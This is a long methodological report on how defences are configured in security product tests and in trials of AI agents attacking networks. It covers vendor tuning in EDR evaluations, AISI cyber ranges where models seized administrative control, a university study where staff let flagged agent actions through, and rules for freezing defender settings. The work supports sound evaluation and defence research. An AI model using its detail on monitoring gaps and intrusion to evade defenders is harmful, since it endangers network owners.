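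An appendix lists the settings that differ from the defaults. For example, Bitdefender turned on monitoring of calls to the operating system's kernel and added four scripting programs to a list of processes. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026), on a product from the German vendor G Data, has the same kind of appendix.

However, the lab publishes reports only for products that pass. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) names nine such products and does not state how many failed. When it released the results, AV-Comparatives (2026) explained that vendors that fail receive detailed feedback in private. Readers can therefore copy the settings of a successful product but cannot learn which settings failed. An average of the published results would also overstate how well the tested products performed as a whole.

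### What aggressive settings cost

AV-Comparatives leaves blocking on in a second test, the *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025), which covers 12 products and 50 attack scenarios. If a product doesn't stop an attack in one phase, the testers continue to the next. Vendors again asked for changes to the default settings, and the lab listed those changes. It then used the same configuration for harmless work, such as opening clean files and running administrators' scripts, so a vendor could not use aggressive settings only for the attacks.

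The settings varied widely, and the most aggressive ones did not always cause the most false alarms:

| Product | Settings that differed from the defaults | Harmless scenarios affected |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Everything enabled and at maximum, "Extra Aggressive" | 0 |
| Elastic | One malware threshold set to "aggressive" | 1 |
| ESET | Main protections set to "Aggressive", among other changes | 2 or 3 |
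| Kaspersky | Cloud service on; anomaly control and sandbox off | 2 or 3 |
| Vendor B | "Non-default settings were used" | 4 or 5 |

CrowdStrike's result suggests that a well-built product can run at its strongest settings without too many false alarms, though a real company's staff do many more things than the lab can test. For a buyer, the table is more useful than a detection rate alone because it shows the false alarms that a known configuration produced.

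AV-Comparatives also puts a price on them. It assumes a company with 5,000 computers and charges a product in ESET's position 3.75 cost units of 1.76 million dollars each:

3.75 × $1,760,000 / 5,000 = $1,320 per computer

That is more than 60 per cent of the $2,132 total cost that the lab calculates for ESET over five years. The licence accounts for $152. The lab took its cost unit from a 2015 estimate of what companies waste on false alerts and adjusted it for inflation, so the exact sum deserves little weight. But unlike MITRE's method, the lab's penalises vendors for an oversensitive configuration.

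The lab sends each vendor details of the scenarios it missed, so it can improve its products. The published tables contain one set of results per product, with no second score for a repaired version.

Vendors A and B fell short of the pass mark and chose to remain anonymous, and their settings are not disclosed. Vendor B had the most false alarms of the 12, so its settings would have been the most useful to see.

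AV-Comparatives (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed the 2026 edition but does not name the other three. CrowdStrike and Kaspersky passed in 2025 but are not on the 2026 list of passes, and it is unclear whether they failed or did not take part.

Even a complete list of settings applies only to the test it describes. Bitdefender enabled its HyperDetect feature for the 2025 test with blocking, but AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March April 2026 Factsheet* (2026) shows the feature disabled, though the editions of the product may differ. A buyer who combines the two results may still be assuming a configuration that nobody tested.

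AV-Comparatives' rules also depend on who will use the product. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the lab left products on their default settings. For its *Business Security Test 2026* (2026), it invited every vendor to configure its product because it reasoned that companies have administrators who do this. Only a few vendors kept the defaults. The reasoning is fair, but an administrator who follows the vendor's guidelines may not choose the same settings that the vendor's engineers chose for a test.

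### Notice, disputes and outside review

Testers and vendors set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on how tests should proceed, and both have seats on its board. AMTSO doesn't test products itself. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Sophos, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs had representatives in the group that wrote version 1.2 of its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026), a test plan from the Polish lab AVLab, refers to version 1.3 as the current one.

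The 2019 version of AMTSO's testing standard requires a tester to send vendors its test plan. At least one notice must go out between two months and five business days before the test starts, and AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days. This guarantees vendors a little over a week to prepare. Testers may also give earlier notice, so the rule would not have shortened the months vendors had before MITRE's rounds.

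Vendors take part in MITRE's evaluations voluntarily, but other testers may include a product whose vendor has declined to participate. A product tested without its vendor's help would presumably run without the vendor's special settings.

AMTSO's summary of the process gives no common rule on who chooses the settings. As AMTSO describes it, the tester explains its method in a plan. Vendors can object before the test, promise not to interfere while it runs, and can comment afterwards. AMTSO posts the comments and its decision on whether the tester complied. Readers therefore have to check each tester's plan to learn about configuration, and a tester could comply with the process while allowing very aggressive settings.

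Testers may offer a separate process for disputes, in which vendors receive evidence of how their products performed and can say whether they agree with the findings. A vendor could use this process to show that the tester overlooked an alert. Unlike a MITRE retest, it does not change the product or the original run.

AMTSO also defines a "golden sample", a version of a product that is designed to be as good as possible, or to do well in a particular test, and that the vendor doesn't distribute to its wider user base. A rule written for a MITRE retest and never released to customers would come close to this definition. FireEye's alert on every login would not, because any customer could have chosen the same setting, however impractical. The definition therefore does little about settings that are available to every customer but that nobody uses.

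In *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), AMTSO's listing of a test by the British laboratory SE Labs, the lab states that each product faced the same threats. That makes the results comparable only if the products' settings are comparable too.

SE Labs' new programme, PIVOT, has attracted some of MITRE's former participants. Testing began in July 2026 and will end in October, and SE Labs plans to publish the results in January 2027. Poireault names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the vendors taking part. Because their names are public before the results are, a vendor that performs poorly will find it harder to drop out of the results unnoticed than in AV-Comparatives' tests.

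The launch announcement, as Poireault reports it, describes the attacks in some detail but gives no rule on configuration. SE Labs will follow each attack from beginning to end and distinguish products that only detected it from those that interrupted it. It will also show vendors their results before publication, partly to help them find gaps. It is unclear whether a vendor could then change its product and ask for another test.

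SE Labs will make its evidence available to Forrester and to Gartner, another firm that advises buyers, before publishing. Their analysts can check whether an alert appeared when the lab says it did. They can judge whether the product was configured realistically only if the evidence includes its settings, and preferably a record of when the vendor last changed them.

### Two results for one processor

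Makers of processors and compilers have also been tempted to tune their products for tests. SPEC, a consortium that publishes tests of computing speed, supplies its test programs as source code, which the tester translates into machine code with a compiler. Compilers have many settings, and those that speed up one program may do nothing for another. SPEC lets testers choose settings for each program and reports the tuned results separately.

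SPEC requires testers to disclose a "base" result, for which they must compile all the programs in a suite with the same set of optimisations. They may also disclose a "peak" result, for which they can choose different optimisations for each program. SPEC intends base to represent a user who cares about speed but doesn't want to spend time tuning individual programs.

Feedback-directed optimisation closely resembles a retest. The tester compiles a program, runs it on sample data to see which parts are busiest, and then recompiles it using that information. SPEC allows this for peak results but not for base results.

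SPEC's *CPU2017 Integer Rate Result* (2021), from an earlier edition of the benchmark, reports that a Dell server scored 201 overall in base and 209 in peak, a gain of 4 per cent. Individual tuning made one program, a version of the Perl interpreter, about 17 per cent faster and the gcc compiler about 16 per cent faster, but three other programs gained nothing. A customer who mostly runs Perl would find the tuning worthwhile, while others could ignore it.

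The same approach would help a buyer of EDR products. The first product below has the results from the earlier worked example, and the second is also invented:

| Product | Coverage before tuning to the attack | Coverage after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 90% |
| Second | 80% | 82% |

A small company with no security specialists would do better with the second product. A bank whose engineers write their own rules might prefer the first, provided the gains hold up against other attacks. If the tester banned tuning, the bank would never learn how much the first product could improve. If vendors advertised only tuned results, the small company would probably choose the wrong product. A ban would also give vendors more reason to tune their products before the test, where readers cannot see it. MITRE's separate runs since 2024 allow this kind of comparison.

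Even for peak results, SPEC forbids "benchmark specials", its term for methods tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they would not reasonably help real programs. One example is a method that recognises a SPEC program by name. The imaginary rule that detected password theft by looking for samcat.exe would break the same restriction.

Under SPEC's rules, a tester can defend an optimisation method by showing that it speeds up part of at least one independently written, real program by more than 1.75 per cent. The test compares the median of ten runs with the method to the median of ten without it. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC applies broader criteria that require judgement. An equivalent rule for EDR would require a vendor's new detection rule to catch an attack that someone else had written.

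SPEC also requires the components that produced a result to be generally available to customers within set periods, with documentation and an option for support. Under such a rule, ESET's new detections from MITRE's retests would have needed a release date. SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest, but it requires them to describe their settings well enough for others, such as a competitor who doubts a figure, to repeat the result with the same machine and compiler.

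### Why an intruder changes the comparison

Tuning a machine for a processor benchmark helps whenever a customer runs the same program with the same settings, because no adversary is trying to defeat the tuning. In endpoint detection, an intruder can change a command so that a rule written for the old one no longer helps.

Access to the test in advance affects base results as well as peak ones, because every tester has SPEC's programs and can try many settings on the whole suite before choosing a common set. That does limited harm when the programs resemble the customer's own. In a security test, a vendor that could rehearse the exact attack would learn which detections to switch on, even if it then had to use one configuration throughout. Requiring one configuration is therefore not enough to make a security result realistic. AV-Comparatives keeps the attack secret, which addresses a problem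 that SPEC doesn't have to consider.

A customer can also use all of SPEC's peak settings at once, since each program is compiled separately. But an EDR product has to detect every attack with all its rules active at the same time, and a rule that helps against one technique may add false alarms across the whole network. If the product were tuned separately for each attack, the combined best results would describe a defence that no customer could run.

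Disclosing an EDR product's settings carries a security risk that disclosing compiler settings does not, because an intruder who knows which programs the product ignores can hide among them. Testers can reduce that risk by publishing the settings after the test and leaving out the text of individual rules, but readers would then find it harder to reproduce the result.

The table sets out the rules for each programme.

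| Programme | Who sets the configuration? | When is it final? | Is it published? | What may the vendor do after a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, detection test 2026 | Vendor requests changes; lab applies them | When testing starts | Yes, for products that pass | Use the feedback in later versions; retests only in rare cases |
| AV-Comparatives, test with blocking 2025 | Vendor requests changes; lab applies them | Applied during setup | Yes, except for two anonymous vendors | Use the details of missed scenarios to improve the product |
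| SE Labs, PIVOT 2026 | Not given at launch | Not given at launch | Not given at launch | See the results early; retests not mentioned |
| AMTSO's standard | No common rule in its summary | No interference during the test | Usually the test plan | Comment; review evidence if the tester offers it |
| SPEC CPU 2026 | The tester, often the manufacturer | Common settings for base; separate settings for each program in peak | Yes | Not applicable; testers may retune for speed |

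## How are the defences set up in current AI intrusion trials?

In MITRE's evaluations, testers run the same attack against every product, and the results describe the products. In an AI intrusion trial, an AI agent tries to break into and move through a network built or authorised for the purpose, and the result describes the agent. That result depends partly on how the defence behaves, which in turn depends on the defender configuration. This configuration covers products, versions, rules, log sources, blocking settings and staff procedures.

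Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 3 of 10 attempts against a company's ordinary defences. The same agent might succeed in 6 of 10 with the monitoring switched off, and in 1 of 10 after engineers had written rules for the commands it used in earlier runs. All three results would be accurate, but only the first would reflect the risk to the company. The second would overstate that risk, and the third would understate it. Comparisons between agents also become unreliable if engineers add their rules after one agent runs and before another does, because a lower success rate for the second could come from a worse agent or a better defence.

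Companies that sell protection against AI attackers, or that sell attacking agents for security tests, gain from an overstated result. The maker of the defensive product in the trial gains from an understated one. The AI model's developer could gain from either, because a powerful model attracts attention and customers but may also face restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model can reach the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework if it can devise and carry out novel attacks "against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. Whether a successful attack counts towards that level therefore depends on how strong the target's defences were.

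### Networks with nothing to stop the agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

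A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI states that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the models it tested were not penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts. The models also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

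The trials had no defences, so the rise from 3 to 6 successes did not come from someone loosening a rule between runs. It could partly be luck. If both versions had the same 45 per cent chance of success on each attempt, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised simpler security tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described AISI's plans for ranges with defensive tools. Fourteen months later, AISI was still testing without them. It promised that future ranges would have active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response, partly because it expected undefended ranges to become so easy that they would no longer distinguish the most capable models from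 one another.

### Endpoint protection without a security team

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a harder cyber range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range had automated endpoint protection, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. It consisted of three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. It had no security operations centre, and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents.

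AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page, advertises both ready-made and custom networks for such tests. This division of work avoids the conflict of interest in MITRE's evaluations, where the vendor configures the product under test. AISI and SpecterOps had no model of their own to promote, although a security company may benefit when a hardened network proves vulnerable.

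The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Diario TI reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* that AISI had expected no public model to complete the range in 2026.

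The defence was weaker than AISI had intended. A router configuration error that AISI's review missed let the models reach internal systems directly from their starting machine, though without login credentials. AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on the range's nested virtual machines. The software patches dated from before September 2026.

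*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' abilities, since better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved their results. But the models could succeed less often against a company that has a correctly configured router, Credential Guard and a security team.

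The router error matters less for the comparison between models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same unintended head start, since it still failed where the two Astra models succeeded. Comparisons with later tests will be harder because AISI plans to correct the error, strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test agents from both outside and inside it. If a new model then fails, it will be unclear whether the model or the stronger network was the cause, unless AISI also runs one of the Astra models on the new version.

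None of the press accounts names the endpoint protection product, its version or its rules, or states whether it could block actions or only report them. "Endpoint protection" could mean a product on its default settings or on its strictest. AV-Comparatives' tests, described in the previous section, show how much the settings vendors choose can vary.

The accounts also don't mention whether AISI changed any settings between runs. It had little opportunity to do so in GPT-6.2 Astra's case. Diario TI dates that model's test to 10–13 November, a period of at most 96 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and the median was 15.4 hours, so the 12 runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total:

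(6 × 5.3) + (6 × 15.4) = 124.2 hours

Some of the runs must have overlapped, presumably on separate copies of the range.

The lack of a security team is the biggest difference from a well-defended company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But he thinks the range may be more secure than many real company networks. According to Diario TI, Haigh believes defenders could detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they react in time.

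The run times give a rough idea of how much time defenders would have. A team that noticed and cut off every intrusion within five hours would have stopped all of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, while one that took 16 hours would have been too late for at least half of them. GPT-6 Astra would have given defenders longer, with a median of 42.6 hours. A real team might have less time, because it cannot react until the intruder does something noticeable, or more, if its first countermeasures slowed the agent down.

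### A university whose staff let flagged actions through

Researchers can avoid building an artificial defence by testing on a live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten security professionals with six existing AI agents and with ARTEMIS, their own system, in which a supervising agent directs several others. All of them searched for vulnerabilities in a large research university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines.

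The university already scanned for vulnerabilities every month with Qualys, enforced strict patching and used firewalls on individual machines. Systems it classed as moderate or high risk also needed intrusion detection, EDR software, central logging and malware protection. The paper does not name the EDR product or describe its rules or blocking settings.

The stronger of two ARTEMIS configurations came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them valid. The other configuration, which used only GPT-5, also submitted 11, but only six were valid. Two of the existing agents refused the task and a third stalled early, so all three found nothing. All these agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to what newer models could do on the same network.

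The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. Lin and colleagues list the lack of authentic defensive conditions among the study's limitations. Part of the defence worked, because it flagged the actions. But staff procedures are also part of the defender configuration, so each approval changed that configuration in the attacker's favour.

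MITRE also barred blocking in its detection tests, but applied that rule to every product from the start. Staff at the university decided case by case, and another research team could not reproduce those decisions without a record of them. Lin and colleagues describe this limitation but do not give the number of approvals or say which participants benefited.

Even one approval could have affected the ranking. ARTEMIS scored 95.2 points, 5.2 more than the professional in third place. Critical vulnerabilities earned 8 points for severity and high-severity ones earned 5, and both earned additional points for technical complexity. Seven of ARTEMIS's nine valid findings were critical or high. If one of these seven had depended on an action that staff would normally have stopped, and the professionals had kept all their points, ARTEMIS would have fallen to third place or lower.

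Normal defences could also have increased ARTEMIS's lead, because the professionals might have lost points too. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, which may have triggered more alarms than one person working alone, but this is a guess without alarm counts for each participant. The study is good evidence of who could find weaknesses in this network when staff let them continue, but weak evidence of whether any of them could have attacked the university without being stopped.

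Repairs, by contrast, could have strengthened the defence during the study. The researchers worked with IT staff to patch the vulnerabilities that participants reported, and the university had fixed all of them before publication. If staff had repaired each weakness as soon as it was first reported, later participants would have had less to find. The results suggest that this was not a large problem. Eight of the ten professionals found the same serious weakness in a remotely accessible Windows machine, and six found the same one in a server management system, so those two weaknesses must have stayed open for much of the study.

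AISI tested its own systems with their usual defences in place. It ran several frontier models as agents in its staging environment, a copy of its working cloud systems that is used for trying out changes and has exactly the same detection systems and defences. One basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. AISI also had a more advanced monitoring system, so this result covers only one layer of the defence. The exercise was meant to find vulnerabilities worth patching, so it does not provide a success rate for attacks.

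### A product that changed without new settings

A commercial EDR product can behave differently from one run to the next even if the testers leave its settings alone. The clearest evidence comes from *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026), which tested AI agents that choose settings for Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used product. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated system for testing network security. Prinos and Brush both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, so they had an interest in results that made the attacker look strong. They also describe the defender configuration in detail.

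Prinos and Brush's network had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. The defending agents could choose among 26 policies, most of which they could set to block an action, log it or do nothing. The researchers turned off Microsoft's cloud-delivered protection because Microsoft updates it independently, which would have added a variable they could not control. Credential Guard was unavailable, as in Zero Energy, because the virtual machines did not meet its hardware requirements. If this problem is common, trials on virtual networks will tend to lack a protection that companies can use on their own computers.

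Defender also has an automated response component that can restrict user accounts and isolate machines. The researchers left it on its default setting, full automation. On 18 May, during an attack with none of the optional policies switched on, it produced 111 account restriction events. Two days later, in the same lab with the same configuration, it produced 991, and new types of restriction had appeared. Neither the researchers nor the defending agents had changed anything that would explain this.

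In early trials, alerts from previous attacks also accumulated until Defender rated the machines as high risk. It then restricted accounts and isolated machines so early that several consecutive runs produced almost no results. The defence had in effect adapted to the attacker's earlier runs, although no engineer had written a rule. In a trial of an attacking agent, this would have made the agent look weaker with each attempt.

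Prinos and Brush reset each machine after every experiment, and after the second of their four pairs of experiments they introduced a fuller clean-up that also resolved old alerts, released isolated machines and reset the risk scores. In the next two baseline attacks, the number of restriction events fell to 2 and 71, but the behaviour was still not stable. In the last pair, the only choice one of the defending agents made was to leave a protection off, which was its default state. The configuration was therefore the same as in the baseline attack, but the number of events rose from 71 to 924.

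The policies that the agents had switched on accounted for less than 2 per cent of all recorded blocks, and the automated component for the rest. A product name, a version number and a list of rules can therefore leave out most of what the defence does. The counts do not directly measure how many attacks were prevented, since one restriction can produce many events and NodeZero may have taken a different route each time.

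Defender's records were also incomplete. Microsoft limits how often some rules report an event, and 2 of 15 interventions that NodeZero had detected were missing from the relevant Defender log. A trial that relied only on the defender's logs could therefore miss some of the agent's failures.

The published details of the four main trials compare as follows:

| Trial | Products and rules | Blocking | Staff | Changes between runs |
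|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, The Last Ones | No defensive tools | None | None | None mentioned |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Endpoint protection; product, version and rules not named in press accounts | Not specified in press accounts | None | None mentioned; router to be corrected in the next version |
| Lin and colleagues, university network | Qualys for vulnerability scans; EDR on higher-risk systems, product not named | Staff approved flagged actions they would normally have stopped | IT staff, who knew about the test | Vulnerabilities patched; dates not given |
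| Prinos and Brush, Defender lab | Microsoft Defender XDR; 26 policies available | Chosen for each policy; automated response fully on | None | Policies changed as part of the test; fuller clean-up added after the second pair |

None of the four combined active blocking with a security team that responded as it would to a real intruder.

### Trials in which the defence fights back

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a better design for measuring how much an active defence matters. It first ran an attacking agent against static training networks, where the agent compromised every machine. The paper then compared attacks on other networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders followed increasingly sophisticated strategies, from guarding a single chokepoint to managing whole groups of machines. Because the infrastructure stayed the same, a change in the attacker's success rate would estimate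 the defenders' effect.

Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026), a press release about research with the company CYBER RANGES, claims that active AI defence reduced attackers' success from 100 to 0 per cent. Alias Robotics sells an AI security platform, so it benefits if attackers always succeed without AI defence and always fail against it. The press release claims full prevention only in "multiple configurations", which suggests that some attacks succeeded in others. Without the number of runs and the settings for each, the drop to zero is not a reliable general estimate of how well AI defenders perform.

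Trials with AI defenders also have more settings to keep constant. If a language model decides which machines to isolate, its version, instructions and permissions are part of the defender configuration, just as detection rules are. The model may also decide differently in two identical runs, so testers would need several runs to separate the attacker's skill from random variation in the defence.

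Prinos and Brush point out that trials of this kind have used open-source tools, such as Wazuh, which follow rules that their operators control. Such tools are easier to hold constant than Defender, and other researchers can inspect them. But they lack the automated response components of the leading commercial products. The six vendors that the research firm Gartner ranks as leaders hold 57.7 per cent of the corporate market, so results against open-source tools may not apply to many of the networks that real attackers face.

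Human defenders are even harder to standardise. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders against an automated attacker and, for comparison, gave the same task to five people experienced in log analysis. They saw only a Wazuh dashboard and could respond only by choosing from a fixed list of actions in a web form. Three faced one attack strategy and two faced another.

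These restrictions gave every person the same information and options, which makes the runs easier to compare. They also removed much of what a security team can do, such as asking a colleague whether a login was genuine or disconnecting a machine by hand. With only two or three people for each strategy, one unusually good analyst could change the result considerably.

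## How should an AI intrusion trial fix the defender's configuration in advance?

Testers should write down the whole defender configuration before the first run and leave it unchanged until the last run. The official 2026 guidance on AI evaluation deals mainly with automated tests of language models, which involve no defender. Testers therefore have to infer many of the rules from what went wrong in earlier trials and product evaluations.

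The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for planning, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, added advice for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Its advice formally excludes tests of AI agents, though it says many of them could follow the same practices. AMTSO's 2019 standard covers the settings of security products, but it was written with conventional malware tests in mind.

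The table lists the rules in the order in which testers would apply them.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An independent party chooses the configuration; vendors advise before the freeze | A company picks settings that suit its own product or model | Inferred; AMTSO requires disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| Testers record everything that affects the defence | Nobody can tell afterwards whether the defence changed | International Network for AI models, AMTSO for products; the rest inferred |
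| They calibrate on harmless work, with an alert limit | The agent faces a defence that no company could run | Inferred |
| They calibrate only on attacks outside the trial | Engineers fit rules to the attack they are about to measure | International Network for test questions; inferred for attacks |
| They assign preset profiles at random and clear the agent's memory | Learning or the passage of time looks like an effect of the settings | Random conditions from *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*; the rest inferred |
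| They repair only breakdowns defined beforehand, then restart the block | Testers repair the defence when they dislike the results | Partly AMTSO and the International Network; restart inferred |
| They never pool results across a change | An average describes a defence that never existed | Inferred |
| They pin versions or log updates, and replay a scripted attack | A product changes during the trial without anyone noticing | AMTSO asks for a policy on versions; replay inferred |
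| They fix any adaptation in advance and test later tuning separately | Improvised changes creep in as "realism" | Inferred |

### Who chooses the configuration

The party that chooses the settings should have no stake in whether the agent succeeds, which rules out both the AI developer and the security vendor. It should also be skilled enough to run a corporate defence. A specialist company built AISI's Zero Energy range and a government agency reviewed it, an arrangement that comes close to meeting both requirements.

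Vendors should still advise on the configuration, because an outsider can easily set up a complex product badly and make the agent look stronger than it is. AMTSO regards results from misconfigured products or disabled features as unfair unless the test plan provided for them. It also requires participating vendors to disclose any feature that would prevent accurate testing, such as one that treats files differently if they have names testers are known to use. The independent party can accept or reject a vendor's advice, but it should record both the advice and its decision.

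Under AMTSO's standard, participating vendors have the right to audit their product's configuration, for example through logs, screenshots or video. If the configuration will be frozen during the trial, they should do this before the first run. If a vendor finds a wrong setting in the second week, the testers have to finish with it or start again.

The AI developer can advise on how to run its agent, but it should try out prompts and tools on a practice network, because a developer that saw the frozen rules could tell its agent which commands to avoid. Real intruders sometimes know which product a company uses, so the testers may want to give the agent the product's name. They should decide this beforehand and give every agent the same information.

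An independent tester still needs funding. AMTSO requires testers to publish how they funded a test and any known conflicts of interest. Disclosure doesn't remove the pressure on a tester who hopes for another contract, so the agreement should also let the tester publish the results regardless of whom they favour.

### What the record contains

The record of the defender's configuration should include the versions of the product and its sensors, the exported policies, the detection rules and their exclusions, the log sources, and the blocking mode for each policy, since one policy may stop an action while another only reports it. The trial with Microsoft Defender showed that a product's name and version are not enough.

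The record should include hashes of the policy and rule files. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The testers can publish the hashes before the first run without revealing the rules to the agent or its developer. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the hashes and check that they match the published ones.

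A matching hash proves that nobody altered the file, but not that the product loaded it. The testers should export the settings from the running product before and after every run and compare both exports with the record. They can avoid many manual mistakes by defining the settings in code. In a post for the vendor Elastic, Garside describes a cyber exercise whose organisers did this and gave every defending team the same set of policies for EDR and system logs. In an intrusion trial, the testers could use the same code to build an identical defence for every run.

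The record of staff procedures should cover who watches the alerts and when, what they may do without permission, and whether they know about the trial. The testers should also log every exception staff make during a run, such as letting a flagged action through.

If an AI system helps to defend the network, the record should also include its model version, provider, prompt, tools and permissions. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It adds that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so a complete record doesn't guarantee identical behaviour.

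When the defender starts is also a setting. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), an AI defender started work 30 minutes before the attacker. It monitored the network, and after a detection it blocked addresses, locked accounts and strengthened the machines under threat. With the same model and prompt, a defender that had only five minutes' notice might have done worse. The study kept the attacking model fixed and varied the defending one, which suits a comparison of defenders. To compare attackers, testers need to keep the defending model fixed and vary the attacking one.

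The best time to approve the record is before the agent arrives. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their methods before they collect data. Its version also has them review a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. For an intrusion trial, that draft could contain empty results tables for each profile, which would make it harder to merge two profiles later to get a better-looking figure.

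### Calibrating the defence

A defence that blocks everything would stop every agent, but it would also stop employees from working. The testers therefore need to run ordinary work on the network before the configuration freeze and limit how many alerts it may cause. This work should include administrators' scripts and remote logins, since these resemble attacks.

The limit should reflect what a real security team could handle, adjusted for the size of the test network. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and its analysts can examine 100 false alerts a day. That is 0.1 alerts per machine. On a test network of 20 machines, the limit over five days would be:

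0.1 × 20 × 5 = 10 alerts

A limit of 100 alerts a day on the test network would seem just as reasonable, but it would allow 50 times as many alerts as the correct limit. Even the correct limit is a rough check because it relies on a small number of alerts. If alerts arrive independently, a configuration that averages 15 every five days will still pass about one time in eight. A longer calibration would catch more of these cases.

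Ordinary work should continue during the trial, because on a silent network any alert would reveal the agent. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* placed a simulated user on each client machine and counted false alerts as a cost to the defender. The automated defender that kept attack costs lowest also had the highest defence costs, while the human operators were best at avoiding false alerts. If the study had counted only successful attacks, that automated defender would have looked clearly best.

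Calibration also needs attacks to confirm that the sensors and rules work, but these must not come from the trial. The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in preparing a model for evaluation. Following AISI, it recommends three separate sets of test questions where possible: a handful to explore with, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result.

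Intrusion trials can't copy this split exactly, because the agent chooses its own route and may repeat a calibration attack. The testers can still calibrate with different scripts and weaknesses and, most importantly, without logs from the agent under test. They can also rehearse with an older agent, whose results would not count. A rehearsal might have revealed AISI's router error before the real runs began. The testers should label the rehearsal logs so that nobody mistakes them for trial data.

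### Assigning profiles to runs

Organisations differ in how well they configure their products, so a single configuration cannot represent them all. Testers can cover some of this variety with two or more preset profiles. AMTSO's *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2016) strongly recommend the most common settings, such as the defaults. A second, hardened profile could follow advice the vendor had already published for customers, provided it met the same alert limit. If the vendor wrote a new hardening guide for the trial, the profile would again reflect tuning by the vendor's engineers.

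The testers should assign the profiles at random. If they ran all the default attempts first and the hardened ones second, they couldn't separate the effect of the settings from that of anything else that changed in between. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested each scenario first without an AI defender and then with one. If the attacking model's provider had altered its service between the two stages, the change would have looked like an effect of the defender.

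Assigning each run to a profile by coin toss can produce uneven groups. With 24 runs, the chance of a 16 to 8 split or worse is about 15 per cent. A better method is to divide the runs into blocks of four, with two runs for each profile in every block, and randomise the order within each block. A change halfway through the trial then affects both profiles about equally. Trials that compare several agents can use the same method, with every agent appearing in each block.

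Between runs, the testers need to clear the agent's memory, including its conversation history, its notes and any files or passwords it stored on the machine it attacked from. Otherwise, by the tenth run, the agent can use information from the previous nine. The testers also need to restore the network and clear the defensive product's old alerts and risk scores, because data from earlier runs can affect the defence too.

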